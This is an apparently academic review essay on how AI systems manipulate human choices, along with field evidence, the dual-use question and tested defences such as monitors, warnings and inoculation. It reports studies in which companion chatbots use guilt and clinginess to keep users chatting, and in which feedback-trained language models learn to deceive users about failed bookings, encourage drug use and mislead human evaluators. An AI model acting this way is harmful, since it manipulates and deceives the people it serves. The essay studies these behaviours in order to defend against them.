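These averages combine many techniques. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, studied one laboratory effect in ordinary shopping. Suppose a shopper is undecided between an expensive good wine and a cheap mediocre one. Adding a third wine that is both worse and more expensive than the cheap one should make no difference, but in laboratory experiments it often makes people more likely to buy the cheap one. Later replication attempts found this decoy effect only in stylised tasks that gave each option's qualities as numbers.

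The researchers analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British supermarket chain. They measured quality by ratings on Vivino, a wine app. The records didn't show what was on the shelf, so the researchers inferred each customer's options from what other people had bought in the same shop on the same day. They then studied 20 pairs of popular wines. In each pair, one wine was cheaper and the other was better, and the two sold about equally well. The researchers tested whether sales shifted when one of the two was superior to the average of the other wines.

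Sales shifted only slightly. According to the regression, if the two wines would otherwise have split sales evenly, the cheaper one's share rose to about 52% when the surrounding wines favoured it and fell to about 49% when they favoured the better one. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of one or two percentage points towards the more expensive wines would have been worth about £19,000 across the choices they studied over three months.

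The effect nearly vanished among people who bought wine often. They may have relied on habit or on their own knowledge of the wines. Their tastes may also have differed from Vivino's ratings, in which case the supposedly inferior wines were not worse by their standards.

This is good evidence that a bias found in the laboratory can also affect what people buy in shops, though it has limits. The shops did not assign their wines at random, and a branch may stock what its customers already like. The analysis adjusts for the price and quality of the range, but it can't rule out that customers' existing tastes explain the result. It also misses any decoy so poor that nobody bought it.

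To compare these results with the games, it helps to put them on the same scale. RaCaS, the winning rule in the competition, had an effect of *d* = 1.16, but that figure uses each player's average over 100 choices, which removes much of the randomness in any single choice. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of one yes-or-no decision gives a fairer comparison:

| Influence | Shift in percentage points | Approximate *d* for one choice |
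|---|---|---|
| RaCaS in the bandit task | 20 | 0.40 |
| Nudges in academic trials | 8.7 | 0.20 |
| Nudges in nudge-unit trials | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Decoys in wine purchases | 1–2 | 0.02–0.04 |

The nudge-unit figure is close to the corrected average that Maier and colleagues calculated by a quite different method. Both are about a tenth of the effect in the game.

Dividing every game result by ten would be wrong, though, because the nudge trials tested few systems that adjust to their users. Most nudges are a single letter, message or form that stays the same whatever the person does, whereas the bandit adversary reacts to every choice. A feed or an assistant that adjusts to its user is more like the adversary than like a letter from a tax office.

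### Emotional appeals in companion apps

The best observations of deployed AI come from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at how these apps respond when someone tries to leave.

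In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Julian De Freitas explains that the researchers chose to study goodbyes because a goodbye is a clear sign that the user wants to go. It therefore provides a record of what the person intended before the influence began, which real settings usually lack. The researchers found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some very long conversations.

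They then audited six popular apps by sending each one 200 goodbyes. Across five of them, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the chatbot physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

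The paper's abstract calls these real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the users' messages and the researchers supplied the goodbyes. The audit measures how often the apps answer a goodbye with clingy lines, not whether those lines keep users from leaving. The cause of the lines is also unclear, because on three of the apps the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some lines may have come from a character's personality rather than from a company's plan to retain users.

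De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 adults to talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes. The software then told them to say goodbye, and the chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds in the chat | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
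|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral reply, although they did recognise it as more manipulative. The physical and needy replies made quitting much more likely. A company that tracked both chat length and quitting would probably drop those two and keep the hint.

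The extra time was short, at most about 80 seconds more than with a neutral reply. Many people who wrote back were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 who continued, about three quarters repeated that they were going, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. The software had prompted everyone to say goodbye, so some people may not have wanted to leave.

Another experiment with 1,160 people tested only the hint and found the same effect after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. People who received it were more curious than the control group but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. Curiosity therefore seems to work without a relationship. The experiment can't show whether guilt would become more powerful after months with the same companion.

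Later studies have looked at real users, though without random assignment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every message with another question, even after the conversation had reached a natural end. One said that his companion would ask him to come back in the evening and report on his day. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes two preprints, each based on interviews with 16 people. One reports a companion threatening suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. These accounts confirm that such messages reach users, but they come from people chosen for their intense relationships with AI, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

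*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) looked beyond farewells, auditing companion apps for dark patterns, which are designs that work against the user's interests. It recorded 87 cases involving misleading, hidden or delayed information and 100 involving the way the apps presented or restricted choices. These counts don't measure how many people each design affected.

None of these studies shows a companion app using anything like the bandit adversary. The apps' tactics are messages to users, and nobody has shown that an app learned them from data on which ones kept users online. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from deliberate prompts, from training for engagement or from some other side effect of training. The evidence supports the broader claim that deployed AI uses influence people did not ask for, but it does not show that commercial products exploit the particular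 weaknesses found in the games.

### What could weaken or strengthen an effect

The bandit adversary depends on hiding the reward the other square would have given. Outside the game, people can often discover what a manipulator has hidden by reading reviews, asking friends or checking prices at other shops. The frequent wine buyers may be an example, since they had plenty of experience that did not depend on what was on the shelf that day.

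Outside the laboratory, people can also leave. A bandit player has agreed to make 100 choices, but a shopper can go to another shop and an app user can delete the app. The quitting scores in the farewell research suggest that the risk of losing users restrains the cruder tactics. That risk protects people less when they don't resent the tactic or when leaving is painful. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika and ChatGPT before and after major updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, and some users wrote as if they had lost a person. Reddit users are not typical, and the updates weren't attempts at manipulation, but someone this attached to a chatbot is unlikely to switch to a competitor over a few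 pushy messages.

Higher stakes should make people more careful. The people steered by RaCaS had only cents to lose, so they had little reason to put effort into avoiding the loss. Someone choosing a pension has far more reason to compare options and ask for advice. But large decisions are often rare, so people may have less experience to draw on and rely more on whoever is advising them. Experiments with small payoffs cannot show which effect is stronger.

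Time and personal data help a manipulator. The bandit adversary started with no information about each player and had 100 trials to learn about them. A companion app may have months of conversations that reveal what its user fears and when they are lonely. *Rooted in Choice* describes stable leanings and suggests that measuring someone's existing bias may be more useful than trying to change it. A seller with a long purchase record could measure a customer's existing bias and place its offers where the customer already tends to choose.

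A real system can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40%. That figure would be lower if people grew wary after the first few attempts, but a system that keeps track of its failures can change its approach. An effect too small to notice in one person can also matter to a company with millions of users, as the wine study's revenue estimate illustrates.

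These influences have opposite effects, and their balance probably differs between settings. Akbulut and colleagues found different results across countries and topics, even with the same AI and much the same procedure. It would therefore be misleading to estimate effects on real decisions by reducing every laboratory effect by the same proportion.

### Why field tests are rare

The obvious way to settle these questions would be to try to manipulate people in everyday life and measure the result. Researchers from the University of Zurich came close to doing this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members mark the replies that change their minds, which gives researchers a measure of persuasion.

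Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum's members that they were in an experiment. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second AI guessed the other person's age, gender, location and politics from their posting history so that the first could tailor its argument to them. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they made it public in April 2025.

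A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify the secrecy and said they had checked every comment before posting it. After the public outcry, they decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It also announced stricter reviews for such studies.

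The experiment had much of what the laboratory lacks: real opinions, a normal setting and people who could ignore the message. But to get these, the researchers gave people no chance to refuse to take part. They also could not properly debrief many participants, because anyone can read a public comment and some readers never reply. Publishing the results would not have fully answered the scientific question either, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. Part of the AI's advantage could have come from which posts it answered and how quickly.

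Asking for consent solves the ethical problem but weakens the evidence. People who know that an AI may try to manipulate them are likely to be on their guard, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Laboratory researchers usually get around this by describing the study vaguely, keeping the stakes small and explaining everything afterwards. Such studies can still upset people. After the farewell experiment, some participants wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had reminded them of abusive former partners.

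A longer study could ask people to agree in advance to unspecified attempts to influence them on harmless matters over several weeks, with the right to stop at any time. On most days they would probably forget to watch for the attempts, and a control group could receive none. The study could test how long influence lasts, how rival information affects it and what repeated attempts do, but it could not ethically include the vulnerable users or the serious losses that cause the most concern.

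## Does knowing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

The case for using these games to protect people rests on four premises:

1. People's weaknesses are regular enough to map.
2. The map covers the weaknesses an attacker would use.
3. Each weakness on the map suggests a countermeasure.
4. Defenders gain more from the map than attackers do.

The researchers who favour this use each argue for only part of it. Dezfouli and colleagues open their significance statement with the motto "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand", then say that understanding the weaknesses of human choice allows people to detect attacks and perhaps avoid them. CSIRO proposed the countermeasures. Donnellan (2021), in the agency's posting of Whittle's article, repeats the proposals for alerts and false trails, and adds that gathering the data for such systems requires proper consent and privacy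 protection.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues come closest to claiming that defenders gain more. They warn that people who profit from manipulation may exploit the belief that nudges barely work, and could appear to meet strict regulations while still doing harm. They want their result to show regulators that subtle changes in how a choice is set up can hurt people. If manipulators already know this and regulators don't, publishing it mainly helps the regulators.

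The motto supports less of this than it seems to. It makes being able to break something a requirement for understanding it, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the attacker understands the target. RaCaS steered people well, and its designers still can't say which part of it made it effective. Taken literally, the motto also implies that anyone who understands a weakness well enough to defend it can exploit it, which is the main objection to publishing a map of weaknesses.

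### How good could the map be?

The bandit adversary steered people it had not encountered before, so at least some weaknesses are consistent across people who play the same game. It is less certain whether a weakness can be triggered on demand in a richer setting. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, tried to use textbook biases against computer hackers. They asked 61 people who had passed a skills test to break into a simulated small-business network over two days and steal data. For 41 of them, the network contained bait such as decoy password files and fake administrator accounts. These participants made less progress than the others (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real route to the data (p = 0.003).

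The first of these results is only just significant, and the researchers ran the groups in different months and made some engineering changes during the study. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of the participants and found no significant effect of the bait on their use of attack techniques. But its model tested only the total amount of activity, so the bait could still have changed which techniques people chose.

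Kim and colleagues also report that scores on four psychological scales predicted which techniques people used, though the direction varied. More reflective people scouted the network less and moved between machines more. The counts of technique use varied much more than the statistical model assumes. Kim and colleagues say this makes their tests more cautious, but it usually makes tests less cautious. After a rough correction, only two of the four scales remain significant.

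A realistic map would therefore have to record situations as well as biases. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (2026), a literature review, takes this approach, sorting vulnerabilities into four domains and adding four groups of conditions that can strengthen or weaken them. It also includes weaknesses that arise from using AI, such as relying too much on its output and checking it less. The three games could not have revealed these weaknesses because no player received advice.

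Other research is unlikely to have filled the gap. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on attacks against AI systems and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use those systems. Their automatic filters may have missed some, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

Training an adversary also can't show that a map is complete. The swap test showed that the adversary finds tactics that suit one model of the player, so its failure to find others doesn't mean that none exist. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for more work to discover unknown influences on choice. The map is probably reliable for known tactics in settings close to the original task, and has gaps of unknown size everywhere else.

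### Why people are harder to patch than software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that much of the optimism about publishing weaknesses comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the company, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. This tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

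Human weaknesses rarely meet these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Similarly, an investor in the investor–trustee game who never sends any money is safe from a selfish trustee, but gives up everything the two players could gain by cooperating.

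Locks may be a better comparison than software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Some locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace each building's master-key system.

Although nobody can patch people, companies and governments can change the interfaces, AI systems and rules around them. These changes to the three games illustrate the difference, though all of them would need testing:

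| Weakness | Asking the player to change | Changing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit task: players don't see the rewards they miss | Try both options more often | Show what the other option would have paid |
| Go/no-go: attention fades late in a dull task | Stay alert | Add breaks |
| Investor–trustee: generous early repayments attract large investments | Invest less | Set a minimum repayment |

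Each change in the middle column requires some effort or money from every player. A change to the game reaches everyone at once, but someone with power over the game has to make it. The comparison with software is weakest here, because a software company normally wants to fix the flaws in its product, whereas a company that profits from its customers' weaknesses has a reason to leave them alone. Regulators may have to force such a company to make the change.

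CSIRO's proposals avoid this problem because people could use them without a company's cooperation. However, disguising one's habits helps only against a manipulator that observes them. The go/no-go adversary never saw its players' responses, so disguising them would have made no difference. Alerts require detecting the manipulation, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Software that detects imitated voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

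### Would attackers need the map?

Attackers and defenders can both learn from a published weakness. The code for RaCaS is public, for instance, and anyone who controls when users receive rewards could adapt it. A regulator who reads the same paper still has to write a rule, get it adopted and enforce it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on what each side would have learned anyway, whether it can use the knowledge, and whether a good defence exists. Publication makes the most difference to people with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A large platform that experiments on its own users is probably above it. Smaller app developers may be within it, but so may consumer groups and regulators. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing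 AI research will help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases. They also reject the excuse that someone else would soon have published the same thing, because they think researchers should ask which policy they would want their whole field to follow.

Control of the environment matters at least as much as knowledge. The defenders in the hacking experiments used knowledge of biases, but they had also built the network and could put bait wherever they liked. On a shopping site or a companion app, the company has that control rather than its customers.

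Fan and colleagues cite evidence that a few conspicuous errors make users reluctant to rely on an AI. This reluctance gives people some protection, since a crude attack soon loses its influence. But an attacker who knows this can earn trust with good advice and save the bad advice for when it matters most. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, which involved no human participants, well-timed attacks achieved more than frequent ones.

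One reply to the dual-use objection is that an AI rewarded for changing people's behaviour can, with enough feedback, find their weaknesses without a map. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users and trained it to get more thumbs-up ratings, without giving it a list of tactics. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs. It had also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error.

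In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly. Training leads to this because treating the two groups differently wins more approval. If 980 out of 1,000 users approve of sound advice and 20 approve only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals, while one that can tell the groups apart can get all 1,000.

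Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's behaviour little but raised its scores on general safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

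This is strong evidence that feedback can teach an AI to exploit a weakness, but it is limited evidence of how often that happens. The users were language models that the researchers had instructed to have the weakness. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and the model became no more harmful.

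In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, they found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

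Training directly on those ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. However, Sharma and colleagues found that a standard preference model, the program that scores an AI's replies during training, did not push strongly in that direction. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies that the model scored highest made little difference to how often they were disempowering. The user ratings are also limited evidence, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better reply.

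Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, is a milder case. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to training, in which the preference model learns to score agreement highly and the AI learns to exploit this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a broader cause. When a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models chose the outside source's answer more often. Some sycophancy may therefore come from models giving too much weight to anything in the conversation, and sycophancy with that cause isn't good evidence that an AI has found a human weakness.

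There is also evidence that changing the reward can help. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working code, the models became more accurate and showed fewer such side effects, although human approval rose only slightly or fell. This supports fixing the AI rather than its users, but the method requires known correct answers, which most conversations about money or relationships lack.

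The reply to the dual-use objection is therefore partly right. Keeping a map of vulnerabilities secret would do little to stop a developer who can train on feedback from millions of people, but a small operator without that feedback might still learn something from a published map. The case for defence is strongest where the harm is accidental. A developer who only wanted satisfied users could end up with a model like the one Williams and colleagues produced, and general safety tests might not reveal the problem. Such a developer has a reason to look for known weaknesses and can change the system.

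### Is "frailty" the right word?

Dezfouli and colleagues' phrase "human choice frailty" can be misleading because it implies that the fault lies in the player. In an invented example, a player makes 100 choices in the bandit task. They pick the target 70 times and get 20 rewards, and pick the other option 30 times and get 5.

| | Target's rewards | Other option's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 70 trials on which the player picks the target | 20 (seen) | 20 (missed) |
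| 30 trials on which the player picks the other option | 5 (missed) | 5 (seen) |
| All 100 trials | 25 | 25 |

The player saw the target give a reward 29% of the time and the other option 17%. If each option had a fixed chance of giving a reward, and the player began with no opinion about either, these results would make it about 88% likely that the target was better, so preferring it is reasonable. The full table shows that the two options had equal rewards in total, and that on the 70 trials when the player picked the target, the other option would have given a reward exactly as often.

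The player's only mistake is assuming that the rewards they see are a fair sample of all the rewards. That assumption works for an ordinary slot machine, whose payouts don't depend on what the player is about to do. It fails here because the adversary "burns" the other option's rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a similar effect in RaCaS as a "false estimate of reality established by incomplete evidence".

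Learning from experience may carry this risk even when nobody is manipulating the evidence. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) studies the "hot stove effect". Someone who has a bad first meal at a restaurant may not go back, so they never find out if the cook was just having a bad day, whereas someone whose first meal was unusually good returns and soon corrects the mistake. People therefore end up too pessimistic about the places they avoid, and the same process may explain why they underestimate how trustworthy others are. But according to the paper, choosing what to try based on past results is often necessary to keep search costs down. On this view, the habit suits ordinary life well, even though it produces biased beliefs.

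Two other facts about the bandit task support this view. The adversary steered simulated Q-learners, which only follow a formula, slightly further than it steered people. Choosing by coin toss on every trial would defeat the adversary, but a player who did this with ordinary slot machines would choose the worse machine half the time.

The word "frailty" fits the go/no-go task better than the investor–trustee game. In the go/no-go task, everything the player needs is on the screen, and pressing the space bar for a triangle is a mistake by the player's own standards. Using the word for the investor–trustee game would mean treating a willingness to trust as a defect.

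If the bandit player's weakness comes partly from who controls the evidence, the natural remedy is to show the player forgone payoffs, the rewards the unchosen option would have given. The player in the example would then see 25 rewards on each side and have no reason to prefer the target. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of the bandit experiments described above showed players forgone payoffs.

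Showing players the rewards they missed may not be enough to protect them. In Naito and Shirado's box game, many players kept giving up a dollar even when they could see what they had missed. Players may also repeat choices out of habit or stay with the target option because they like its pattern. An adversary that could no longer hide rewards might still use their timing, for example by giving the target's rewards early to create a strong first impression.

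A fair test would randomly assign people to see or not see forgone payoffs, and would include a second adversary trained on players who can see them. If the bias nearly vanished even against the second adversary, hidden evidence would be the main problem. If it stayed near 70%, the weakness would lie more in how people choose, and the word "frailty" would be easier to defend. Showing forgone payoffs would be harder outside a game, because they are often unknowable. A travel site can show the price of the hotel a customer didn't book, but not whether they would have enjoyed the stay.

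## Trials of warnings, monitors and training

Most of the protective measures that researchers have tested on people leave the manipulative AI as it is and change what its user sees or knows. Such measures can improve recognition (people spot manipulation when asked to look for it), decisions (people follow manipulative advice less often), or both. Some trials measure only recognition, but a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other.

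### A monitor that reads the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors chatbot conversations. After each exchange, the program sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, with definitions of five tactics: giving empty flattery, praising one brand more than others, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. If Llama detects one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, and the user sees the name of the suspected tactic and a question prompting them to reconsider. The chatbot's reply stays on the screen unchanged.

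In the trial, 150 Americans planned an imaginary week in Paris and then researched a work presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to use a tactic in ten of its 28 replies. Participants made a decision after each one. In the Paris task, for example, the chatbot called one hotel "a boutique gem" and gave the other a single plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings on Google.

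The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 30. Everyone could flag any message that looked manipulative.

| What the group received | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged the scripted tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| The same briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
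| Live warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings reduced compliance significantly. None of the measures significantly increased flagging, and 80% of participants flagged none of the scripted tactics. The groups also gave similar answers when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been. The warnings therefore seem to have improved decisions without helping people recognise manipulation. Flagging may understate what people noticed, though, because someone who has already seen a warning about a message has little reason to flag it.

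Compliance can fall without judgement improving. Eight of the ten decisions were to accept or decline a suggestion, so anyone who became warier of everything would have scored better on them. The tasks also included choices after ordinary replies, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the warnings changed those choices. The scoring also counted skipped decisions as resistance, and people skipped 18% of the decisions at the very end of the tasks.

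The hotel choice is more convincing because one option was clearly worse. Half of the group with no protection (15 people) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible warnings (4 people). That is a large difference for such small groups, although participants didn't have to pay for or stay in the hotel they chose.

### The cost of false alarms

In the group with dismissible warnings, the program missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised 4.1 alerts during the 18 replies that had no scripted tactic, which means about a third of its warnings were false alarms. Two of the researchers checked a sample of replies by hand, and each found a tactic in only 2% of the unscripted ones, so few of the extra alerts can have been correct.

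A much larger share of the warnings would probably be false in ordinary use, because the chatbot in the trial used a tactic in more than a third of its replies. Suppose a normal chatbot does so in 5 of every 100 replies. With the same error rates, the program would catch about 4 of those 5 and wrongly flag 21 or 22 of the other 95, so roughly five out of six warnings would be false.

People who see that many false warnings may stop reading them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated security warnings lose their effect, though changing their appearance slows the decline. They also cite an experiment in which a mistaken monitor turned people away from accurate information. The 18-point drop in compliance comes from a session of 30 to 40 minutes full of manipulation, so it is little evidence of how people would respond to a monitor that flags honest replies every day.

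A less sensitive program would raise fewer false alarms but miss more manipulation. The best setting depends on the stakes. A false alarm about a restaurant is a brief distraction, but one about sound medical advice could lead someone to reject it.

### Labels from the manipulator's own plan

DISARM is an interface that marks manipulative messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asks about managing money towards high-risk choices. Before each reply, the chatbot writes a private plan that names at most one of 17 tactics and one hidden motive. DISARM takes its labels from this plan, which avoids the problem of detecting manipulation but only works in an experiment.

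Real manipulators won't reveal their plans, so the researchers also tested a language model that judged the text alone. Its agreement with human labels was close to chance (Cohen's κ between 0.01 and 0.11). The two people who supplied those labels agreed only moderately with each other (κ between 0.35 and 0.49), so the task is hard partly because people disagree about which messages are manipulative. The two people who checked the AI Watchdog conversations agreed much more closely (κ = 0.78), perhaps because the tactics in that trial were more blatant.

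After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM shows a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags under the replies mark emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, how it may work on the user, and the motive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

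The trial had 488 American participants. Each chose a topic they felt unsure about and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had DISARM. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased and were less inclined to believe that the chatbot meant well (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). Their intention to act on the advice fell by less, about half a standard deviation. The trial shows better recognition and a smaller change in belief, but its only evidence about behaviour is what people said they intended to do, because nobody had to make an actual decision.

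DISARM users disputed the chatbot's advice in 28.4% of their messages but questioned its motives in only 4.6%. They asked for sources or proof in about 1%, and in 40.5% they continued the conversation without any resistance. Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like this could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when they would do better to leave.

Since every chatbot in the trial was manipulative, the trial can't show the false-alarm rate or whether DISARM users would still accept good advice. It also can't separate the effect of the detailed tags from that of the opening notice.

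### A warning that detects nothing

A general notice may provide much of the protection that warnings offer. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short text explaining that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. People read it before a conversation in which an AI tried to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the average change in view by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

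A fixed warning that detects nothing can therefore remove around half of an AI's influence. DISARM's tags may add to that, but the gap between 48% and 78% doesn't show how much, because the two trials used different chatbots and topics. The percentages also make the effect sound larger than it was. The political warnings reduced the change by about two points on a 100-point scale.

People who saw the warning did not report significantly less trust in AI generally. But a warning before every conversation is a false alarm whenever the AI is honest, and Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also weakens helpful persuasion, such as the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, some AIs had instructions to argue from facts, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across the conditions the researchers combined, so people may have been discounting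 sound arguments along with misleading ones.

### Training people in advance

Inoculation training is meant to build resistance to manipulation before it begins. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. He proposed that exposure to a weakened argument would help people resist a stronger version later, just as exposure to a weakened virus helps the body fight the real one.

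According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, psychological inoculation often combines a warning that someone may attack a person's view with an advance refutation of that attack. Newer versions teach people about a manipulation technique, so that the protection might carry over to claims they have never seen. The short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* warn viewers about a technique, explain what is wrong with it, and then show a harmless example, such as a clip of incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Researchers call this advance training "prebunking".

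In most trials, people get better at naming the manipulation technique. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, players of the online game *Bad Vaxx* identified the right technique 53% of the time, compared with 47% for a control group. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) recounts that inoculation videos on YouTube raised correct answers by about 5 to 10%.

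They found a larger gain in their own field study. They showed a 19-second advertisement about scare stories to British Instagram users aged 18 to 34, and later asked a sample of users to judge a made-up headline. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6% identified the manipulation in the headline, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

This result is encouraging, but the test was weak. The quiz had one question with two possible answers, and people who had watched the video did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. Only about 1% of users responded. Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomisation, and the researchers tested only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, who may already have been more interested in the subject. The study also did not measure whether anyone believed or shared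 less misinformation.

Five months would be unusually long for the effect of a single video. Van der Linden and colleagues note that inoculation often wears off, and that memory of the lesson is a leading predictor of how fast it does. A short lesson on one technique may last longer than a broad one because there is less to remember. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that booster sessions aimed at memory can prolong the effect (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*).

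### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person can catch more manipulative messages by getting better at telling them from honest ones, or by labeling more messages of both kinds as manipulative. In an invented example, someone reads 50 manipulative messages and 50 honest ones. Before training, they label 30 of the manipulative messages and 15 of the honest ones as manipulative. The table shows two possible results of training.

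| | Before training | After, with better discrimination | After, with more suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages caught (of 50) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Honest messages wrongly accused (of 50) | 15 | 15 | 26 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 65 | 75 | 64 |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 0.78 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

On a quiz that contained only manipulative messages, the person's score would rise from 60% to 80% in both cases. When honest messages are also counted, the person makes ten more correct judgements with better discrimination but one fewer with more suspicion, because 11 extra false accusations outweigh the ten extra catches.

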